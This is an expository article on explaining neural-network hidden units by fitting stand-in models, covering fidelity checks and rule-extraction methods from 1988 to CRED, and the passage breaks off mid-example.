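# Explaining a neural network's hidden units by training further models on their inputs

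## The basic procedure and how it is checked

A neural network computes outputs from inputs through a long chain of additions and multiplications, and training on examples sets the constants in that chain. The hidden units are intermediate quantities that no programmer chose and that usually have no evident meaning. One way to find a meaning for a hidden unit is to train a further model to predict the unit's value from the quantities that feed it, and then to read the new model in place of the unit. If nobody can read some parts of the new model, the same step applies to those parts. The idea comes from rule extraction, the attempt to turn trained networks into if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Since 2024, researchers have also applied the idea to whole layers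 of language models.

### A network small enough to write out

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that fits on a few lines. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. These feed a layer of three hidden units, which feed a second layer of three, which feed two outputs. Every connection has a weight, a constant multiplier. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products (plus a constant, the bias, which is zero here), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off at zero goes by the name ReLU, and the number that comes out is the unit's activation. In the first hidden layer the activations are

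$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2), \quad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2).$$

For the input (0, 1) the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. The first unit of the next layer, call it $h$, has weights 2, −7 and 1:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 7b + c),$$

which comes to 3 for the same input.

That formula is complete, and it is still a poor guide to the unit. The largest weight in it belongs to $b$, and $b$ is always zero, because $x_2$ is never negative. On every input the network can receive, the formula reduces to

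$$h = 8x_1 + 2x_2 + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

A person can hold this description in mind: mostly $x_1$, a little $x_2$, and something extra when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$. Deriving it required both the weights and a fact about the inputs.

Whether the short version explains anything depends on what $x_1$ and $x_2$ are. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in "understandable terms", which should come from knowledge of the task. By that definition the source code of Linux is interpretable, even though it is overwhelming. Brevity is therefore a separate requirement from understandable terms, and hidden units in large networks tend to meet neither. Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, has 34 MLP layers (the parts that process every token position separately through one layer of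 hidden neurons). Each layer has 10,240 neurons, and each neuron takes in 2,560 numbers through two sets of weights, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). None of these numbers has a name, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual suspected reason, given in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them.

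### Fitting a stand-in

For units like these nobody can do the algebra by hand, and the procedure replaces it with fitting.

1. Run a body of data through the network. For each example, record the unit's activation together with the lower-level features, meaning the quantities that are to explain it: network inputs, activations of an earlier layer, or features that someone has already found there.
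2. Choose a form for the stand-in model and fit it to these pairs, with the lower-level features as its input and the activation as its target.
3. Check the stand-in on examples that played no part in the fitting.
4. If anything in the stand-in is still opaque, go back to step 1 and treat that part as the unit.

The true answer to the network's task appears nowhere in this list. The stand-in learns from the unit, whatever the unit does.

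Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, carried out the first three steps on a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The unit they chose, neuron 96, takes in a patch of five by five pixels. They first reduced its activation to a yes or no, above 0.0004 or not, picking the threshold that carried the most information about the label the network would output. They set a threshold for each pixel in the same way. Then they ranked the pixels by the size of their weights and searched through rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", minimising

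$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R),$$

where $E$ is the share of examples on which rule and unit disagree, $C$ is a measure of the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets the price of complexity. A rule requiring 5 of 13 conditions disagreed with the unit on 0.025% of examples. Raising the price gave a 3-of-4 rule with 0.043% error, and raising it again gave a rule about one single pixel with 0.13%. Their complexity measure starts from the number of conditions a rule contains when someone spells out all its alternatives, $M\binom{N}{M}$, which for these three rules is 6,435, 12 and 1. The jump from 12 conditions to 6,435 bought less than two hundredths of a percentage point. (Error rates this low need some care. If a unit is on for one input in a thousand, the rule "never on" is right 99.9% of the time.)

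An explanation can be a rule, but it can also take other forms. For the unit $h$ above, a rule might be "$h$ exceeds 5 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5", which is right on about 91.5% of inputs spread evenly over the square. A decision tree, which applies a series of such tests, could follow the true boundary in steps and get closer with each test. The formula $8x_1 + 2x_2$ is off only by the last term. A small network with one ReLU unit reproduces $h$ exactly, but has a hidden unit of its own. A text description, such as "responds mainly to $x_1$", is the easiest to read but the hardest to score, because a person or a language model has to turn it back into predicted activations.

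The measure of simplicity depends on the form of the explanatory model. A rule is simpler when it has fewer conditions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explores using a transcoder as a stand-in for a whole MLP layer. The transcoder has more units than the layer it approximates, but it counts as simple because it is sparse, meaning that few of its units are active on any one input.

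### Repeating it, downward and inward

Step 4 covers two situations. In downward repetition, the stand-in is readable but its inputs are hidden units, as in a rule about $h$ in terms of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The remedy is to explain $a$, $b$ and $c$ in terms of the layer below, and to continue until only network inputs remain. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how two tree-based methods do this by replacing every term about a hidden activation with a set of rules about the layer beneath. The number of rules can grow quickly. If a rule has three conditions, and each is replaced by two rules of three conditions, one substitution produces 8 rules with nine conditions each. A second substitution of the same kind produces 4,096 rules, before any simplification. The running time of both methods grows exponentially.

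Errors also accumulate. The stand-in for $h$ was trained on the true values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, but in the finished explanation it receives approximations of them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this by using the network itself to compute the true inputs to each layer they explained. This measures each layer's error separately, but not the error of the whole chain.

Inward repetition leaves the lower-level features as they are and explains the hidden units of the stand-in, which is itself a small network. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) uses this method, training a new subnetwork for any unit with too many inputs and repeating until every unit has few. Downward repetition passes only through quantities that the original network computes, but the original may contain nothing that corresponds to the new hidden units introduced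 by inward repetition.

Neither kind of repetition is guaranteed to produce something readable. Odense and d'Avila Garcez studied three digit-classifying networks. In the two trained end to end, the last layer yielded compact and accurate rules, but the third layer's rules had a higher error however complex they became. They suspected that many of the third layer's inputs were individually too weak to be included in a rule but strong enough together to matter. In the remaining network, they had trained the earlier layers separately as an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input), and even the last layer yielded no accurate rules of any complexity. They left open whether a better search would help.

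This procedure is decompositional, meaning that it explains a network through its internal units and layers. The main alternative, the pedagogical method, ignores the network's internals and fits one explanation to its inputs and outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the idea to Craven and Shavlik in 1994 and the name to Andrews and colleagues a year later. Both methods can use the same decision-tree algorithm, differing only in the target it is trained to predict. Because a pedagogical method doesn't examine a model's internals, it works on any model, but it can also succeed completely without explaining $h$. The survey by El Mekkaoui and colleagues also describes "eclectic" methods, which examine the units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

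### Three checks

A stand-in's fidelity is how well it agrees with the model it imitates, and its accuracy is how often it is correct. Craven and Shavlik (1995) already reported the two separately in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and they can differ greatly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of a digit classifier with rules, then tested the rules and the original network on 1,000 images altered to fool the network. The network classified none of them correctly and the rules classified 376 correctly, so the rules were more accurate on these images but disagreed with the network on at least 376 of them.

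The weakest check of fidelity asks how well the stand-in predicts the unit. For yes-or-no activations the share of disagreements will do. For continuous ones the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true activation on example $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average activation. (For a whole layer the squares become squared lengths of vectors.) Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Values above 1 occur too: Shabalin and Piotrowski got them on Gemma 3 4B by discarding all but the most active neurons and making no further correction. The stand-in $8x_1 + 2x_2$ for $h$ has an FVU of about 0.016 on evenly spread inputs, so it accounts for more than 98% of the variance.

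A stronger check puts the stand-in into the network in place of the unit or layer, which gives a replacement model, and looks at what happens to the output. If the original assigns probability $P(y)$ to each possible output $y$ and the replacement model assigns $Q(y)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit.

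A stand-in can predict $h$ very well and still fail this check. Suppose the small network has a new output stage with two labels, A and B, that takes in $h$ and also $a$, which reaches it through a connection that skips a layer, as in transformers. The score for B is $z = 6(h - 2a) - 3$, and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the input (0, 1), $h$ is 3 and $a$ is 1, so $z$ is 3 and B gets a probability of 0.95. The stand-in predicts 2 instead of 3, which lowers $z$ to −3 and B's probability to 0.05, for a KL divergence of 2.7. The stand-in's prediction always equals $2a$, which is $8x_1 + 2x_2$, so the output depends only on the part of $h$ that the stand-in missed, 1.6% of the variance. As a result, the replacement model never favours B, while the original does on an eighth of all inputs.

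In real models, a replacement with worse reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on top. The result had a much higher FVU than transcoders did but a lower KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour.

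Swap-in results are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a loss of 2.48 for a language model trained on cell data, 4.63 with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and 12.67 with those layers removed. The transcoders thus recover about 79% of the reduction in loss that the layers provide. However, removal is a weak baseline, and the transcoders still raise the loss by 2.15. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the correct token's probability falls to about a ninth of its former value on (geometric) average.

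The result also depends on how many layers are replaced at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders for each layer of a four-layer language model. Swapping in one at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, and swapping in all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Training the four together, each on the imperfect output of those before it, reduced the increase to 0.32 at best. But when these jointly trained transcoders received the original model's values as input, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. They had learned to cancel one another's errors, which can make the output right even if no transcoder describes its layer accurately.

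For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. It does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the stand-in reaches its output by the same steps as the original. The strongest of the three checks tests for this by making changes, the simplest of which is to the inputs. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the recorded data. Then $h$ is exactly $10x_1$ on that data, and a stand-in with that formula has an FVU of zero and a KL divergence of zero. But on the input (0, 1), $h$ is 3 and the stand-in gives 0.

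The other check is to alter a value inside the network, make the corresponding change in the replacement model, and compare the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this in 2025. They had added correction terms to their replacement model that made its activations and outputs match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, so prediction and swap-in checks on that prompt could not reveal any differences between the two. One layer after an alteration, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers.

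Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks that replacing a network one step at a time offers some protection, because a replacement that must match the true values after every step has limited room to diverge from the network's computation. He shows that it can still diverge, and he proposes comparing Jacobians, which tests how the replacement and the network respond to very small changes in their inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that replacements spanning several layers have more room to diverge, because they can turn a computation of many steps into a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour.

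The severity of the strongest check depends on how the alterations are chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues split their model's weights into small parts and searched for the most damaging way to switch off, wholly or partly, parts that were supposed not to matter on a given input. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They do not think a good decomposition should survive every such search, and researchers have not agreed on how much it should survive.

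## 1988 to 1997: rules for single units, and new subnetworks for units that resisted

The earliest methods for explaining single units used the network's weights and trained no new model. They assumed that every activation is close to 0 or 1. Each connection then contributes either its full weight or nothing, and a unit is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. (Networks of the time passed this sum through a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a ReLU, and a steep enough curve behaves like a switch.) Explaining the unit means finding the combinations of inputs that turn it on.

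### Searching for combinations

The obvious search tries single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and makes a rule from every set whose weights are enough to exceed the unit's threshold whatever values the other inputs take. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this the subset method and treat the work of Saito and Nakano in 1988 and of Fu in 1991 as versions of it. Their example is a unit A with four inputs. Inputs B, C and D have the same positive weight, and E has a negative weight of the same size. Because E can only make the unit less likely to turn on, it enters the rules as "not E". The search finds five rules and drops one as redundant. Together, the remaining four mean that A is on when any three of B, C, D and not-E are true.

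With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ sets to consider, and the number of rules can also grow quickly. If a unit has ten equally weighted inputs and is on when at least five of them are active, a complete list of rules has $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ conjunctions, one for each set of five inputs, and none is redundant. For a unit that needs at least ten of twenty inputs to be active, the number is 184,756.

Every implementation therefore cut the search short. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and, by Towell and Shavlik's account, still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. A four-condition limit would also produce no rule for the five-of-ten unit. Towell and Shavlik estimated that, for one of their own problems, the lowest safe limit could require examining more than 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead and ended up with about 300.

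(How far Saito and Nakano were explaining hidden units is open to dispute. Their rules ran straight from inputs to outputs, because they had no names for the units in between, and Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, say that the method only explains particular outcomes. Fu's algorithm is the clearer case of a rule search for single units.)

Better search methods help only up to a point, because part of the difficulty is in the problem itself. Audemard et al. (2021) compared several families of yes-or-no classifiers on nine explanation and verification queries. A computer can answer all nine for decision trees in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but none is tractable for Boolean neural networks with hidden layers. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether a set of extracted rules is free of contradictions and whether it fixes an output for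 every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard once the rules may describe inputs by combinations of linear inequalities, so no polynomial-time method exists for either unless P = NP. These are worst-case results, and a particular network can be far easier. The methods of the 1990s succeeded where training had left the weights or the activations in some regular pattern.

### Grouping similar weights

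Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from the subset method could often be written as a single M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold. The five-of-ten unit needs only one such rule. To find these rules without searching the subsets, they treated inputs with similar weights as interchangeable rather than giving each input its own importance.

An early version appears in Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, with a unit that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10. Three of the weights are near 6 (6.2, 6.0 and 6.0) and four are near 3 (3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1). Giving each group a single weight turns the unit into the test

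$$6.1\,s + 3.2\,w > 10,$$

where $s$ counts the active inputs in the strong group and $w$ those in the weak group. The unit is on if two strong inputs are active, or one strong and two weak, or all four weak. As ordinary conjunctions this would take 22 rules. The grouping has a small cost. The three largest weights of the weak group add up to 10.1, which just clears the threshold in the original unit, while three times 3.2 is only 9.6.

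The full algorithm of 1993 merges the closest weights into groups until no two groups lie within 0.25 of each other, and replaces each weight with its group's average. It deletes any group that cannot change whether the unit is on, and any group whose removal makes no difference on the training examples. These changes shift the point at which units turn on, so the algorithm retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed. Finally, it writes one rule per unit and restates that rule without weights, unless that would take more than five rules. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, whereas the subset method's grows exponentially.

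Towell and Shavlik tested the method on networks built from if-then rules. They took the rules for each problem from the biological literature, translated them into a network with a hidden unit for each intermediate term, and then trained the network on examples. Each of these hidden units therefore had a name before training, and they assumed that it kept its meaning afterwards. One problem was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that initiate the expression of a gene, in stretches of 57 letters. The other was to recognise splice junctions, the points at which a cell removes superfluous DNA on the way to making a protein, in stretches of 60. On their own, the promoter rules classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, though half of them were.

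On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate on unseen examples as the network they came from, and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method in the comparison. On splice junctions, they were about as accurate as the network and C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, while the subset rules did much worse. The M-of-N method also produced far fewer rules. It extracted nine from one promoter network with 3,000 connections, while the subset method produced 322 rules for promoters, with 1,582 conditions in total. A biologist could also learn from the M-of-N rules, because they left out the part of the textbook theory that concerns the twist of the DNA helix.

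Fidelity on the training examples was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But on the examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, meaning the accidental patterns it had picked up from its training examples. That is useful in a classifier, but a drawback for anyone who wants the rules to explain the network's mistakes.

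Towell and Shavlik also tried an artificial problem whose answer they knew, which was to pick out the examples in which exactly two of six features have a certain value. Expressing this with plain conjunctions takes 15 rules of six conditions each, while M-of-N needs only "at least two, and not at least three". Whenever the method learned this concept, it extracted the correct rules. However, the networks failed to learn the training data when started from 7 of the 15 deliberately corrupted theories.

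Several of the nine promoter rules still compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, thought such rules too detailed for people to reason about, and proposed choosing the M-of-N rule whose ideal weights are closest to the unit's actual weights. For $k$ inputs there are $2k \cdot 3^{k-1}$ possible rules, or 393,660 for ten inputs. But if the inputs are −1 or +1, each choice of M and N leaves at most one candidate, which uses the N inputs with the largest weights, and only 30 candidates remain for ten inputs. On promoters, the method produced a single rule that requires 5 of 13 listed letters. The rule was right on 87.6% of unseen examples, compared with 94.2% for the network. The rules and the network both scored about 96% when predicting politicians' parties from their votes. The method compares weights, and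 similar weights do not by themselves limit how often the rule and the unit disagree.

Both approaches need units that behave like switches, and Towell and Shavlik's also needs units that start out with a meaning. The 1991 paper gives some idea of what happens when units start without a meaning. Towell and colleagues added five hidden units with near-zero random weights to the splice-junction network, each reading a window of 20 letters. Some of the new units did not settle near 0 or 1, so the experimenters had to steepen their activation curves during training. The resulting rules could be named only by the window they covered, but they were fairly stable. Of 20 conditions in a typical set, 14 recurred in at least six of the nine other training runs.

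### NeuroRule: few connections and few values

In an ordinary network all hidden units start from random weights, and their activations can fall anywhere in their range. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, dealt with this by reducing the network until a complete table of its behaviour was small enough to write out. Their worked example is an invented classification called Function 2. Each record describes a person by nine attributes, among them salary, commission, age and house value, and the person belongs to Group A in three cases:

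- age under 40 and a salary of 50,000 to 100,000;
- age 40 to 59 and a salary of 75,000 to 125,000;
- age 60 or over and a salary of 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else belongs to Group B. The network had to learn this from 1,000 labelled records with some noise added. It received the nine attributes as 86 yes-or-no inputs, plus one input that was always on and supplied the thresholds. Each input for a numerical attribute indicated whether the value had reached a certain level. For example, one input was on for salaries of at least 25,000 and another for salaries of at least 50,000.

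**Training.** The network minimises its classification error plus a penalty on all its weights $w_i$,

$$\epsilon_1 \sum_i \frac{\beta w_i^2}{1+\beta w_i^2} + \epsilon_2 \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The first sum pushes small weights towards zero but levels off for large ones, so it acts roughly as a fixed penalty for each weight the network keeps. The second sum stops the remaining weights from growing too large.

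**Pruning.** Suppose training has brought every output within $\eta_1$ of its target on some example. Let $w$ be the weight from an input to a hidden unit and $v$ the weight from that unit to an output. The input is 0 or 1, so deleting $w$ changes the hidden activation by at most $|w|$ and the output unit's sum by at most $|vw|$. The output's S-shaped curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the output changes by at most $|vw|/4$. If $|vw| \le 4\eta_2$, the error stays within $\eta_1 + \eta_2$, and if that sum is below 0.5, the network still classifies the example correctly. The algorithm deletes the weights with $|vw| \le 4\eta_2$, or the one with the smallest $|vw|$ if there are none, then retrains and repeats. It stops when accuracy would fall below a chosen level, here 90%.

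The paper reports that the network for Function 2 began with four hidden units and 386 connections, though its formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. Pruning left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven inputs. Accuracy on the training records was 96.3%.

**Clustering.** The hidden units use an S-shaped activation function with values from −1 to 1. For each unit, the algorithm goes through the training records one by one. An activation within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of an existing cluster joins the nearest one; otherwise, it starts a new cluster. The algorithm then replaces each activation with its cluster's average. If this lowers the network's accuracy too much, the algorithm reduces the tolerance and repeats the clustering. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, it reduced the activations of the example's three units to 3, 2 and 3 distinct values.

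**Tabulating.** Three, two and three values make 18 combinations, and Lu and colleagues computed the network's outputs for each. Five of the 18 favour Group A, and three rules cover them:

- unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 1 and unit 3 at −1;
- unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 at 0 and unit 3 at 0.24.

These rules use only five different activation values, and the next step is to find the inputs that produce them. No unit has more than five inputs left, so this means checking at most 32 combinations per unit. One of the remaining inputs indicates whether the person receives a commission, and in these data only people with salaries below 75,000 receive one. The values have the following meanings in terms of age and salary.

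| Hidden unit | Value | When the unit takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | salary under 75,000; or salary 75,000 to 125,000 and age 40 to 59 |
| 2 | 0 | salary under 100,000 and age under 40 |
| 2 | 1 | salary 100,000 or more; or age 40 or over |
| 3 | −1 | salary 75,000 or more; or salary 25,000 or more and age 60 or over |
| 3 | 0.24 | salary 50,000 to 75,000 and age under 40; or salary under 25,000 and age 60 or over |

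(At one point the paper gives the meaning of an age input the wrong way round. Its coding scheme and its final rules both require the reading used here.)

Replacing the activation values with these conditions gives 14 candidate rules. Most are impossible, for example because they require someone to be both under 40 and over 60, and one is a special case of another. The remaining four together make up Function 2. Two cover people under 40, one for salaries of 50,000 to 75,000 and the other for salaries of 75,000 to 100,000. The third covers ages 40 to 59 with salaries of 75,000 to 125,000, and the fourth covers ages 60 and over with salaries of 25,000 to 75,000.

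The pruned network classified all the test data correctly, so its errors on the training records were probably caused by the noise. C4.5 fitted the same training records better, with 98.7% accuracy, but its accuracy on the test data was 96.0%. It used 18 rules, and those for Group A include conditions on house value and loan size, neither of which affects the true function.

NeuroRule also recovered two other functions exactly. On Function 4, which also involves education, it produced five rules. Two of them made no errors on 10,000 new records, and the worst was right 78.3% of the time. One rule is wrong because it assigns people of 60 or over with little education to Group A if they earn less than 75,000, omitting the true function's lower limit of 25,000. Of the eight functions tested, the pruned networks beat C4.5 on three, tied on one and lost on four. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding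 Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, likewise report rules comparable with those from decision trees in accuracy, number and length.

### Splitting a unit that still has too many inputs

Enumerating every combination of inputs is easy for a unit with five yes-or-no inputs, but a unit with twenty has more than a million combinations, and the rules would be unreadable even if a computer found them all. Lu and colleagues proposed hidden-unit splitting for units like this, and Setiono devoted his 1997 paper to the method.

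The step begins with a pruned network whose activations already fall into clusters, and builds a new three-layer network for the troublesome unit. This subnetwork takes the inputs that still feed the unit, and has a new hidden layer and one output for each of the unit's clusters. It is trained on the old examples with new targets: 1 for the output that corresponds to the unit's cluster on that example, and 0 for the others. (If unit 3 above had needed splitting, its subnetwork would have had three outputs, and a record in the 0.24 cluster would have had the target 0, 1, 0.) The subnetwork then goes through the whole procedure of penalised training, pruning, clustering, tabulating and substituting, which produces rules that connect the inputs to the unit's clusters. If a hidden unit of the subnetwork has too many inputs, the same step applies to it.

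The recursion ends when every unit has few enough connections, or when a new subnetwork fails to simplify the connections between the inputs and the unit above it. In the second case, the unit keeps its long list of inputs.

This is the first method described so far that trains a new model on a hidden unit's own behaviour. The subnetwork's accuracy on its targets therefore also measures its fidelity to the unit, at least in the unit's clustered form.

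A subnetwork can be simpler to describe in rules than a single unit, even though the unit only adds up its inputs and applies a curve, because the subnetwork's new layer can break a long sum into shorter ones. Suppose the subnetwork for the five-of-ten unit ended up with two hidden units, one whose activation rises with the number $p$ of active inputs among the first five, and one that does the same for the number $q$ among the other five. The original unit is on when $p + q \ge 5$. Six rules express this, each requiring $p \ge k$ and $q \ge 5 - k$, for $k$ from 0 to 5. Spelling out "$p$ is at least 1" through "$p$ is at least 5" takes 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 31 conjunctions, and $q$ needs another 31. The total is 68 rules, compared with 252 for describing the original unit directly.

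Substituting the conditions for $p$ and $q$ into the six rules gives all 252 rules again, so the explanation is shorter only if the reader accepts $p$ and $q$ as terms in it. Training also may not find this division.

Lu and colleagues say that most of the problems they had solved did not require the step, and they name one that did, a genetic classification problem with 60 attributes. Setiono applied the method to data from molecular biology and signal processing, and reported reasonably compact rules with high predictive accuracy. These results do not show how closely the subnetworks matched the units they replaced.

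Splitting was rarely necessary, probably because pruning removes connections for as long as accuracy allows, which leaves few units with many inputs. Someone who has to explain a network as it stands cannot prune it, and would find too many inputs at nearly every unit.

### What pruning and clustering discard

NeuroRule's rules describe the pruned network, whose 17 connections remain after many rounds of deletion and retraining. Lu and colleagues note that the unpruned networks were more accurate on their problems than the figures they report. The M-of-N method also retrains the thresholds before producing its rules. These changes don't matter if the aim is a good set of rules, but if the aim is to find out how a given network works, the rules explain a modified version of it.

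Clustering then removes the differences between activations in the same cluster. These differences can be large, because the tolerance is 0.6 on a scale only 2 wide. The output table for Function 2 allows a rough estimate of when they would matter. With unit 1 at −1 and unit 2 at 0, the output for Group A is 0.93 when unit 3 is at 0.24, and 0.11 when unit 3 is at 1. Since the output is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum, it must pass 0.5 when unit 3 is at about 0.66. A cluster with an average of 0.24 could include activations above 0.66, and for those the rules would give the opposite answer to the network. NeuroRule guards against such errors by measuring accuracy with the cluster averages in place. This detects a net loss of correct answers, but it misses changes where new errors are offset by an equal number of corrections.

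Setiono and Liu acknowledge in *NeuroLinear* that the earlier algorithm is also restricted to yes-or-no inputs, because a small number of input values has to determine each activation. Cutting every numerical attribute into intervals beforehand avoids this restriction, but it limits where the rules can set their thresholds. NeuroLinear instead accepts numerical inputs and allows weighted sums as conditions. Setiono and Liu demonstrate it on a network for diagnosing heart disease, pruned to two hidden units and ten connections, which was right for 86% of the training patients and 80% of the test patients. One of the units has seven inputs, and its rule compares a sum of seven terms with a limit, which is hardly more than the unit's own formula.

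Once the yes-or-no inputs have fixed values, the condition for "no disease" shrinks to

$$C_4 + 21.87\,C_{10} \le t,$$

where $C_4$ and $C_{10}$ are two numerical measurements and the limit $t$ depends on the patient's other attributes. This is short enough to read, and it can still mislead. The paper works out four cases, and in two of them $t$ is 90.07 and 53.95. But $C_4$ is never below 94 in these data and $C_{10}$ is never negative, so no patient can meet either condition. For those groups the network simply diagnoses disease every time.

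### Thrun's objection

All these methods explain one unit at a time. Thrun objected to this approach in 1994, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, several units together represent a concept, and individual units typically don't correspond to any clear logical entity, so turning each unit into a rule doesn't make sense. Thrun also argues against requiring networks to be built so that each unit has a clear meaning, because this would exclude most existing networks and discourage the distributed representations that researchers often credit for networks' ability to generalise.

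Function 2 contains a small distributed representation. Unit 3 takes the value 0.24 for people under 40 who earn 50,000 to 75,000, and also for people of 60 or over who earn less than 25,000. The younger people belong to Group A and the older ones to Group B, and unit 2 is needed to distinguish them. The value 0.24 therefore has no natural name. NeuroRule still finds the right rules, because it tabulates the units jointly and then replaces them with conditions on the inputs. The objection is therefore stronger against methods that label each unit, as Towell and Shavlik's does, than against methods that use the units only as an intermediate step in deriving rules about the inputs. However, joint tables quickly become large, since ten units with three values each give 59,049 combinations.

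Thrun's alternative, validity interval analysis, tries to prove a proposed rule about the whole network by contradiction. The rule has the form "if each input lies in its given interval, then the class is C". The analysis starts from the assumption that some input within those intervals produces another class, expressed as an interval for the output. It then narrows the intervals of all units in turn. Working forwards, it computes the range of values each unit can take, given the units that feed it. Working backwards, it computes which values of the earlier units are compatible with the later ones. Each calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. If any interval becomes empty, the assumption is false and the rule holds for every input it covers.

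The small network from the previous section shows the principle. To prove the rule "if $x_1$ is at least 0.5, then $h$ is greater than 3", we assume the contrary, that $h$ is at most 3. With $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the unit $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2)$ is at least 2, $b$ is 0, and $c$ is at least 0. Then $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 7b + c)$ is at least 4, which contradicts the assumption. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require interpreting $a$, $b$ or $c$.

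To find candidate rules, Thrun started from single examples and gradually widened their intervals for as long as the analysis could confirm the result. He tried this on a network that computes the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints, and asked which settings are safe, meaning that the arm does not hit the table it stands on. Some of the rules were very general. For example, the rule that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at or below 90.5 degrees and the third is at or below 27.3 degrees covers 17.1% of all settings. But the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, and rules made of intervals can only approximate it with smaller and smaller boxes. On average, the first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the settings, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%.

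Each of those rules is provably true of the network, a guarantee that neither NeuroRule nor the M-of-N method can provide. Thrun expected this guarantee to matter more in deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods can accumulate. However, the analysis requires solving many linear programs, and it can fail to confirm a correct rule because it treats the layers one at a time. It also doesn't explain the hidden units. Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to convert arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and thought that the best description of a complex network might be the network itself.

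## 2001 to 2021: decision trees fitted layer by layer

NeuroRule explains a network by tabulating every combination of hidden activations, which is practical only after heavy pruning and clustering. In 2001 Sato and Tsukimoto introduced CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction), which fits decision trees to the recorded activations instead. The tree learner chooses which units to test and where to put the thresholds, so the network doesn't need to be pruned. Later researchers extended this to deeper networks by fitting a set of trees for each layer. They had the most difficulty combining the trees into rules about the inputs.

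### CRED's two steps

CRED handles networks with one hidden layer. Its first step runs the training examples through the network and records the hidden activations. C4.5, the tree learner that served as NeuroRule's competitor, then learns to predict the output class from those activations. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, adapt a small example from the original paper, in which the tree tests two hidden units:

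- if $h_2 \le 0.5$, the class is 2;
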